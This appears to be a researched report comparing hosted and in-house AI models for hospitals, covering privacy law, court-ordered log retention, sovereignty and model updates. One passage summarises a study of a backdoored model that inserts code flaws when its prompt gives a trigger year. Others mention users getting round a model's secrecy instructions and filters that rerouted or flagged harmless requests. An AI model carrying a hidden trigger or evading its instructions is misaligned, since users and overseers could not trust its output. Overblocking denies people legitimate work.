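Providers do lose data. In 2024, attackers broke into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, and obtained information on about 190 million people. A large provider may still have better security than a small hospital, and people often offer this as a reason to prefer hosted models. But the provider's risk comes on top of the hospital's, since the hospital keeps its own records either way. Suppose that attackers have a 5% chance of breaking into the hospital in a given year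 and a 1% chance of breaking into the provider. If both hold the patient's data, the chance that at least one copy leaks is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%

With an in-house model, the risk stays at 5% unless the new installation gives attackers another way in. A hospital with nobody to maintain the installation could easily add more than one percentage point of risk, and then the hosted model would be safer.

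The third premise is true, but it applies to much more than AI. Hospitals already send blood samples with names on them to outside laboratories, and patient records to software companies and insurers, relying on promises each time. Anyone who accepts these arrangements needs a reason to treat AI providers differently, and there are some. Free-text questions can reveal more than a laboratory form, a popular provider gathers questions from thousands of organisations in one place, and many providers monitor conversations for misuse. Providers may also want the data for training, although OpenAI and others do not train on business customers' data by default.

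### The court order to keep OpenAI's logs

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news organisations had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

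OpenAI asked the court to reconsider. Wang refused because it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. District judge Sidney Stein also refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

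The order did not cover every customer, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains.

| Service | Usual practice | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| API, standard terms | OpenAI removes logs after 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer decides how long to keep chats; OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days | No |
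| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers | No |

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI continued to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to certain listed web domains. Most of these appear to be news sites, so this should affect few hospitals.

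OpenAI opposed the order and appealed, but still had to keep the data. Its promise to delete data from consumer accounts and the standard API within 30 days therefore held only if no court ordered otherwise. A doctor in Germany who deleted a chat about a patient that June could not make OpenAI erase it before the autumn.

Zero retention gave much better protection, because OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. Enterprise customers had weaker protection than their exemption suggests, because OpenAI did store their chats. The court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them, but another court could decide differently.

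On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld orders that OpenAI give the news organisations 20 million of the consumer chat logs it had retained, with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* adds that OpenAI had proposed to search for the relevant conversations and hand over only those. Stein rejected OpenAI's objection that handing over the full sample would invade users' privacy.

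OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs. If the total were 20 billion and the sample of 20 million were random, any one conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. For a doctor with 500 conversations, the chance that at least one was included would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

Courts can also order the disclosure of a single known person's conversations. In December 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in Canada, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

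A court can also order a hospital to produce the logs of an in-house model. But the hospital would know about the demand and could argue for its patients, whereas most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not involved in the copyright case. The hospital would also avoid lawsuits that have nothing to do with medicine. It can't simply delete everything, however. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) warns that organisations that delete data may face questions about their duty to preserve evidence.

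### Contracts under HIPAA and GDPR

The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health plans, most healthcare providers, and the companies that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. It generally does not protect test results that a patient pastes into a public chatbot herself, because the company that runs the chatbot is not working for her hospital.

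A hospital needs a written contract with each business associate. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists what the contract must include. The associate may use the data only as the contract permits, must report breaches, must bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and must return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The associate also faces penalties if it breaks the rules, so the hospital does not rely on the contract alone.

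Regulators enforce the requirement to have a contract. Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million after investigators found that it had stored patient data on a Google cloud platform without such a contract, according to HIPAA Journal. At the summit that Morgan Lewis describes, the official in charge of enforcement said HIPAA's security rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology.

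The contract has two gaps. It allows any disclosure the law requires, so it would not have stopped a court order like Wang's. The hospital also often has to take the company's word for its security. A rule proposed in January 2025 would require written verification at least once a year that business associates have the necessary safeguards, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* reports that the government has postponed the final version by more than a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that even the new date is only a projection.

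The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs personal data in Europe. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers diagnosis and treatment by professionals with a duty of secrecy. The article applies whether the data is used on a hospital's computers or an outside provider's, so an in-house model needs a legal basis too.

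Article 28 of the GDPR applies when a hospital, as the "controller" of the data, uses an outside "processor" such as an AI provider. The processor may act only on the hospital's documented instructions, must allow audits, and needs the hospital's permission to bring in subcontractors. If a subcontractor fails to meet its data protection obligations, the processor remains liable to the hospital. The European Commission publishes a standard contract for this purpose in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021).

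In *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the European Data Protection Board concludes that a hospital should have the name, address and contact person of every company in the subcontracting chain readily available at all times, however low the risk. An in-house system usually involves far fewer companies to list. The board also notes that a contract cannot override the law, which matters most when a foreign government's law applies.

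An audit may not settle what a provider has kept. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations have since accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data. These are accusations in a bitter lawsuit, but if lawyers backed by a court cannot agree on what a company has stored, a hospital with an audit clause is unlikely to be able to establish it.

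### Zero retention

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider processes the question in memory and keeps neither the question nor the answer. This removes most of the risk that the provider will later keep, lose or disclose the data. The provider still has the data for the seconds or minutes of processing, and the customer has to trust that the system works as described.

Not every customer can get such an agreement. OpenAI requires prior approval. It also offers a weaker alternative that keeps customer content out of its abuse logs, except for images and files in rare cases.

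Zero retention also conflicts with checks for misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon could spread the work over many harmless-looking questions, and a provider that deletes each one cannot see the pattern. Anthropic's *API and data retention* therefore requires 30 days of retention for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, unless the company expressly authorises an exception. Under the same policy, Anthropic retains flagged content and data subject to legal holds regardless of the customer's retention arrangement. Researchers who study toxins or dangerous viruses are probably more likely than most customers to have their questions flagged.

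According to Anthropic, a hospital with a HIPAA contract can use these models, but only with the 30-day retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company began to back away from the requirement in September after business customers complained. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's documentation still lists the requirement for those models and their successors. Anthropic plans to replace the requirement, in phases from autumn 2026, with an arrangement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud space they control.

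OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero data retention for its strongest models in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and previewed a system that looks for danger across several interactions. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the content stays on the customer's computers or under encryption keys the customer holds, and OpenAI receives only limited safety signals. If this arrangement works as planned, it will considerably weaken the privacy argument for in-house models, because customers will no longer have to choose between a leading model and control of their stored data.

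### Removing identifiers

A hospital can also remove the patient's identity before it sends the question. Under HIPAA, it can either delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, full dates and record numbers, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA no longer restricts the data after either step.

Removing the name alone achieves little. Consider an area with 25,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that nobody else in the area shares a given person's combination is:

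(1 − 1/58,400)²⁴⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 65%

Birth date and sex single out about two thirds of the residents. If the hospital gives only the year of birth, each person shares a birth year and sex with about 155 others, which is much safer. But a medical question also contains a diagnosis. If the patient has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the expected number of others in that group with the same disease is about 0.016. Anyone who knows of the diagnosis can then probably work out who the patient is.

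Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) rejected, for similar reasons, the idea that anonymising chats would keep them private. Free text is especially hard to anonymise, since a letter may mention that the patient is the local head teacher. Thorough anonymisation can also remove details needed to answer the question. A doctor needs the patient's age to choose a dose, and the order of events to tell a side effect from a symptom.

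European law treats such data differently depending on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025) concerned comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the agency could identify the people who had commented, so it had to tell them in advance that it would pass on their comments. The case concerned the data rules for EU institutions, which closely follow GDPR. By the same reasoning, a hospital would still have to inform patients even if it replaced their names with codes.

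### Encrypted processing

Encryption normally protects data while it is stored or travelling, but a model needs readable text to work on. Some processors can now keep that text hidden from the company that owns the machine, a technique called confidential computing. It works in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip.
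2. It computes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it.
3. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it trusts.
4. Only then does it send the question, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

If the provider changed the software to save questions, even under a court order, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's computer could refuse to send anything. This answers the third premise better than any contract. But the hospital now has to trust the chip maker's design, and someone has to inspect the approved software to make sure it doesn't record questions. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory, usually with access to the machine.

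A cloud company that stores only encrypted patient data still has legal duties, even if it has no key. HHS, the US health department, considers such a company a business associate and points out that encryption does not keep data available or protect it from corruption by malware.

### How in-house systems leak

An in-house model avoids sharing patient data with an outside company, but staff may still be able to see it. They are more likely than a provider's engineers to know the patient, so they have more reason to look. The model's logs also create a new set of sensitive data, since they record which patients doctors were unsure about and what they suspected. Administrators who can read every log could learn more from them than from many individual records.

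A model can also memorise its training text. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google showed that people could extract hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some passages had appeared in only one training document. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' letters therefore risks exposing parts of those letters to anyone who can use the model. The hospital also has no simple way to erase one patient's data from the model's weights.

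The easiest way to protect patient records is not to train a model on them. An open-weight model that a hospital downloads and runs unchanged cannot have learned that hospital's records, unless they were already public or had leaked. VerifAI's developers trained its writing model on answers drawn from published abstracts, so it has no confidential patient data to leak. When a question requires a patient's details, the system can retrieve them for that question alone, and the hospital can later delete them from the index.

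Retrieval can also leak confidential information, because the search program often has permission to read everything. If a hospital indexes all its letters and a receptionist asks which patients on a ward have HIV, the program may find the relevant letters and the model may summarise them. Instructing the model not to reveal secrets is poor protection, because users can often get around such instructions. The search program should check each user's permissions before it retrieves a document, so that the model never receives text the user isn't allowed to see. Bayer faces the same problem with its internal documents if staff on one project are not supposed to know about another.

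The index itself needs protection too, because the original text can sometimes be recovered from embeddings, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings, and recovered full names from clinical notes. Longer documents are probably harder to recover, but an organisation should still guard an index of patient letters as carefully as the letters. According to He and colleagues, clinical users prefer a local index for this kind of data, but research papers often underestimate the work of maintaining one.

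### Staff who use public chatbots

If a hospital offers no AI tool, or only a poor one, staff can still send questions to outside tools from their phones. Many American doctors adopted OpenEvidence on their own. At the HIPAA summit, regulators named patient data reaching an AI company without a contract as a key risk. The 2025 order covered the kind of consumer accounts that staff are likely to use.

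Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a week that contain patient details. With a good hosted model under contract, all 1,000 go to a company that has agreed to protect them. With a weak in-house model, staff might take 300 to public chatbots instead. The in-house policy then does more harm if sending a question without a contract is more than about 3.3 times (1,000 / 300) as risky as sending it under one. The risk could well be that much higher, given the difference between a consumer account and a contract with zero retention.

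A ban on public chatbots is hard to enforce on personal phones, so the approved tool has to be good enough that staff want to use it. A hospital that can securely run an in-house model of that quality has a strong privacy case for doing so, at least for questions with patient records attached. If a hospital cannot, a zero-retention contract would probably protect its patients better than an in-house model that its doctors avoid. The case for in-house models is stronger for a drug company with an unannounced target, because removing names does not hide the target and a single leak could erase years of advantage over competitors.

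## The case for in-house models from sovereignty and control

A provider that never leaks a question still has power over the organisations that rely on it, and its government may be able to direct its use. Either may be able to read the data, stop the service, or change the model. Bašaragin and colleagues want the organisation to control every component, which would limit all three powers. But some are much more likely than others to affect a hospital, and there are often cheaper protections than running a model in-house.

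### US law and data stored in Europe

A hospital in Lyon can require its American provider to keep all its data in Paris, but US investigators could still obtain it. The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Investigators need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can contest in court.

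Another US law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, goes further by letting intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that officials can compel US technology companies to help with this collection until March 2027. In late November 2026, a court ruling on the programme was still secret, although Congress was already considering whether to renew the law.

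The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data from the EU to the United States because of US surveillance, the first in 2015 and the second, the Privacy Shield, in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that in both cases US practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and for people's ability to challenge misuse of their data (redress). The 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, left standard contracts available as another legal basis for transfers, but the sender must check whether the law in the receiving country allows the recipient to honor the contract.

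A third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has applied since 2023. The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged it, but the EU's General Court upheld it on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October. Because he had brought the case directly instead of through a national court, he had to prove both that the framework affected him personally and that it was unlawful (EU Law Analysis, 2025). Someone else could therefore bring a new challenge through a national court, as Schrems did.

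The framework also depends on American bodies whose independence is in dispute. One is a privacy board that oversees how intelligence agencies apply the promised safeguards. The administration removed two of its members in 2025. A court ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended that order, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). Another is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the promises companies make under the framework. After the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* undermined the commission's independence, the privacy group noyb, which Schrems co-founded, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. But EU and US officials expressed confidence in November that the ruling does not threaten the agreement, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy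 Framework* (2026).

Those officials run the framework and noyb campaigns against it, so neither is neutral. A hospital can lawfully rely on the framework for now, but it would be unwise to sign a ten-year contract that works only if the framework survives, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors.

US authorities have little reason to want a French doctor's questions about pre-eclampsia, and the same is probably true of almost all questions doctors ask. A hospital faces a much greater risk from ordinary criminals. The sovereignty argument for in-house models is stronger for a national database covering tens of millions of people, or for an organisation whose patients include politicians and soldiers. However, an in-house model does not protect an organisation from its own government, and a US court can order a European drug company with American operations to produce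 documents wherever its servers are.

### France's Health Data Hub

France has spent years trying to move a national health database out of reach of US law. The Health Data Hub, a public body created by a law of July 2019, gives researchers access to health records, including data on national health insurance reimbursements. The government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host the records without a competitive tender, saying that only Microsoft had the technical capacity. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, critics included patient groups, senators and the national health insurance fund. In 2021, the anti-corruption group Anticor reported the lack of a tender to the financial crime prosecutor.

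Marchandon reports that the data protection authority refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of US law. The concern was what US authorities could demand, not anything they were known to have taken. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

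On 23 April 2026, the Hub announced that it would move to Scaleway, a French cloud company. In its press release, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is called in French, says it compared bidders over two and a half months against more than 350 technical requirements. It expects to manage its own copy of the main national health database between late 2026 and early 2027.

Moving to a French company does not by itself satisfy French rules. France requires any company that hosts health data to hold a certificate called HDS, but HDS does not require immunity from foreign law. A stricter certificate, SecNumCloud, requires that immunity and limits who may own and govern the company. Mondaq reports that a French law requires the Hub to move to a host with SecNumCloud by the end of 2026. In April, Scaleway was still working towards SecNumCloud certification, according to Compare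 the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*, which left little or no room for delay.

The Hub had studied how to leave Azure as early as November 2019, but it took almost six and a half years to choose a replacement. Even then, every bidder met only part of its needs, and some security features still had to be built. An organisation that may want to leave a foreign provider should therefore expect the move to take years, even with planning from the start.

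The choice of Azure harmed the Hub even if no American official ever asked for a record. Legal uncertainty about who could read the data seems to have done more damage than any actual reading. The regulator's refusal left the Hub without a permanent copy of the full database, and the Hub now expects the move to make access much smoother for researchers.

The Hub, however, moved to a cloud under domestic control instead of buying its own computers. Domestic control of the cloud deals with most of the risk from foreign law. A hospital with the same worry could run an open-weight model on such a cloud and let someone else maintain the machines.

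### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor.

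Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison was running a program that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The program received its last reply shortly before 9:58 pm and an error message a minute later (Willison, 2026). American customers, whom the order did not target, thus lost the model less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

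Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's probable legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but had never used one this broadly. Because the letters are private, a hospital that uses an affected model may get no warning. Britain, a US ally, asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

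The effect on patients was probably small. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been piloting the model, but Carns named no hospital and described no harm to patients. The models had been on the market for only three days, so few clinicians can have depended on them. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them.

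OpenEvidence's departure from the UK and the EU two months earlier probably affected more doctors, since it removed an established clinical tool entirely. The company attributed its departure to local regulation, and no foreign government ordered it, so hospitals can also lose a service because of their own country's rules. Running a model in-house protects a hospital if a supplier leaves, but the hospital still has to follow those rules.

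### Would several providers be enough?

A hospital that has contracts with two or three providers can switch if one fails. This would have worked in June, when every other company's models remained available, but it works less well if the same government can stop all of the providers' models.

Suppose two American providers are each unavailable 1% of the time for their own technical reasons. Both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. Now suppose that once a decade the US government stops foreign access to both for 19 days, about as long as the June withdrawal lasted. That averages about 46 hours a year, more than 50 times as much as the technical faults. Adding a third American provider would almost eliminate the technical risk but would not reduce the political one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how likely such a broad order is.

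Events later in June suggest that the political risk is not confined to one company. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model more widely after the government approved this in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that companies now need permission in practice to release a leading model. However, delaying a new model is much less disruptive than withdrawing one that hospitals already use. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the government has not published its framework for these decisions and that it is unclear which models the framework covers, so customers cannot easily plan around it.

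In-house systems also stop working. If a hospital's only server fails once a year and takes two days to repair, the hospital loses 48 hours of service, about as much as it would lose on average to the imagined political stoppage. A small hospital with one part-time engineer could easily lose more.

A hospital would probably be best protected by using a hosted model for everyday questions and keeping a downloaded open-weight model, with a search index, ready to run on its own or domestic computers. The two would rarely fail at the same time. Bracy quotes the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans. Staff need to test the reserve model regularly with real questions, because they will have no time to fix weaknesses they discover during an emergency.

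### When the model changes

A hosted model can change in at least three ways. The provider may replace the weights but keep the model's name, so answers shift over time, which is often called version drift. It may retire a version and make customers move to a new one. It may also keep the weights but change other parts of the service, such as the hidden instructions or the filters that decide which questions the model may answer.

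A provider's filters can change which model answers a biomedical question. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon. On 7 August 2026, it narrowed the filter and reduced the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A hospital that tested Fable 5 on laboratory results in July might therefore have been testing the weaker model much of the time, while the same questions could have gone to Fable 5 itself by mid-August.

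That change helped clinicians more than drug researchers. Questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. The chemist who wants to know whether a class of compound damages the liver might well be affected. Filters can also become stricter. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, its new security filter flagged more harmless programming requests than before.

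In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions to measure version drift. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from about 87% to 82%. More than 5% of the answers may have changed. If 10% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the score would fall by five points, but 15% of the answers would have changed. Models have improved a lot since then, so the drop is weak evidence of whether updates today raise or lower accuracy, but it shows that a newer version is not always better at a particular task.

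A hospital could retest the model after every update, but this takes a lot of specialists' time and may not reveal a rise in harmful errors. Suppose two specialists each spend ten minutes marking each of 400 answers, which takes 133 hours. If the update raises the rate of harmful errors from 4% to 6%, the hospital should expect 24 errors instead of 16. Two such tests could easily differ by eight errors through chance alone, so the hospital would often miss this 50% rise. With monthly updates, the marking would take 1,600 hours a year.

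Keeping one version avoids this, but it also keeps that version's mistakes. If a hospital receives 1,000 answers a month and a new model would halve a 4% rate of harmful errors, every six months of delay means about 120 more of them. A hospital should therefore want to control when it changes models rather than avoid changes. Many hosted services offer a weaker form of this control by letting customers request a dated version until the provider retires it. A contract that guarantees a long overlap between versions would meet most hospitals' needs if it also covers the filters.

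### Annex 22 and validated processes

Drug manufacturers have a stronger need for a fixed version. They have to validate important processes by documenting evidence that each one consistently gives acceptable results. If a component changes, that evidence may no longer apply.

In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft of Annex 22, which would add AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes LLMs and other generative AI from these applications. Manufacturers may use generative AI for less critical tasks if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable. The final text may differ from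 the draft.

The draft annex's requirement for fixed models gives only limited support to the case for in-house models. A manufacturer that downloads an open-weight LLM and never changes it meets one of the draft's conditions, but the draft still excludes the model from critical work. A small text classifier, such as VerifAI's checker, comes closer to meeting the conditions because it can always give the same label to the same pair of texts. The annex covers only the manufacture of medicines, so a research department asking about the published literature does not have to follow it, though the reasoning behind fixed versions applies there too.

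### Does checking a source require control?

A reader needs only the cited paper to check a claim, no matter who owns the system that cited it. A doctor in Leeds who saved an OpenEvidence answer in March 2026 could still open its references in May, after the company had left the UK, because the papers are on PubMed and the publishers' websites.

An investigator who wants to know why the system gave a wrong dose has to see the exact question, the documents the search returned, the instructions to the model, and the answer. To run the question again, they also need the same version of the index, the same search settings, and the same model.

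Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst (2025), in *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, show how much the search alone can affect accuracy. They built a system that answers from PubMed abstracts and cites their PMIDs. In tests that all used GPT-3.5 and a tenth of PubMed, it answered 63% of questions correctly with the worst of four search methods and 86% with the best. In the full version, a keyword search selected abstracts, a second program ranked them, and the model received the top ten. Accuracy was 90% when the keyword search selected 50 abstracts and 87% when it selected 100. To explain an answer, an investigator would therefore need to know how the hospital's system searched as well as which model it used.

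Stuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-3.5 makes their results harder to reproduce, because OpenAI updates its models. They published their code, but nobody outside OpenAI can keep a copy of the model. They set it to pick the most likely token every time, which makes its answers more consistent but does not help once OpenAI changes the model. Even an in-house model may not repeat an answer exactly, since tiny rounding differences between processors can occasionally change which token the model picks.

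Most investigations don't need an exact repeat. If the log shows that the search returned an outdated guideline and that the answer repeated its dose, the cause is reasonably clear. Rerunning the question is more useful when the log is ambiguous. The investigator can remove the guideline, ask the question again, and see whether the dose changes. If it doesn't, the dose probably came from the model's training. A hospital that runs the search itself and uses a hosted model only to write the answer can keep nearly all of this evidence, but it can't rerun old questions on the same model once the provider retires it.

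Readers can verify claims without controlling the system that made them. Investigators benefit from control but do not always need it. Controlling a system also does not ensure that its answers come with sources. Four systems illustrate the possible combinations of control and checkable sources.

| | Runs on the organisation's own computers | Runs on a provider's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives sources that readers can check | VerifAI, with its own index and a model trained to cite | Stuhlmann and colleagues' system, which cites PMIDs but sends each question to GPT-3.5 |
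| Usually does not | Mistral-7B v0.1 without training in how to cite | ChatGPT in 2023, without search |

The untrained Mistral model usually left references out, while ChatGPT often made them up. Bašaragin and colleagues mention a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT fabricated 69% of the references in its medical answers.

### What still comes from abroad

Even a system that runs entirely in-house usually depends on other countries. VerifAI's Serbian and German developers used a model from the French company Mistral, training answers from OpenAI, an Nvidia processor and records from the US National Library of Medicine. If full sovereignty required every part to be domestic, almost no hospital could achieve it.

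OpenAI cannot take back the training answers after delivering them, and Mistral cannot change weights that a hospital has already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments face the same limit, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An order like the one in June could prevent the release of the next open-weight model, but it could not switch off copies that hospitals already run.

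Chips are a more serious dependence because they wear out and become obsolete. The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries. The Biden administration planned a rule that would limit exports of both chips and the weights of closed models based on the buyer's country, but would exempt open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration dropped that rule in 2025. If a similar rule returned, a hospital could keep using its existing chips for several years but might be unable to replace them or add more.

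Open weights can also contain unwanted behaviour from the start. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hospital that downloads a model cannot find such a trigger by looking at the weights, and its own tests would probably miss it. A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send patient data to anyone, but it could still give bad advice. References offer some protection, because a reader or a separate checking program can compare the advice with papers that the model's developer did not write.

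If the US library stopped offering its downloads, an in-house copy of the literature index would continue to work, and few users would notice at first. But the copy would no longer receive records of new trials or retraction notices, so answers based on it would gradually become less safe while still citing real papers.

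## What an organisation gives up by running its own model

A hospital that controls its own model and keeps its index up to date may still get worse answers, pay more, or run the system less safely than if it used a hosted service. How much it loses depends mainly on how large a model it can afford to run and how many questions its staff ask.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days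 earlier.

Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a hospital would notice.

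The three-month lag applies only to hospitals that can run the largest models. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, needs about 1,000 GB of memory, or 16 data-centre graphics processors that together cost $240,000. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs two of these processors, which together cost $30,000, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters needs one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics processor costing under $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) gives dental schools and networks of small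 practices as examples of organisations that may be unable to run large models.

The hospital's own caution adds to the lag. If it spends three months testing a model that is already three months behind, and then uses it for a year, it ends up 18 months behind. A hospital that stays on a fixed version of a hosted model also falls behind, but it starts from a better model and can usually switch without buying hardware.

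### Local and hosted models on the same tasks

*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested hosted and downloadable models on two sets of clinical questions. The first set had 207 radiology cases, in which the model picked a diagnosis from a list based on the patient's history and a written description of the scans. The second had 130 multiple-choice questions on eye disease.

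| Model | Where it runs | Radiology cases | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 91.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hosted | 89.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large server | 81.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | One processor | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | One processor with 80 GB | 83.1% | 77.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | One processor with 16 GB | 80.7% | 66.2% |

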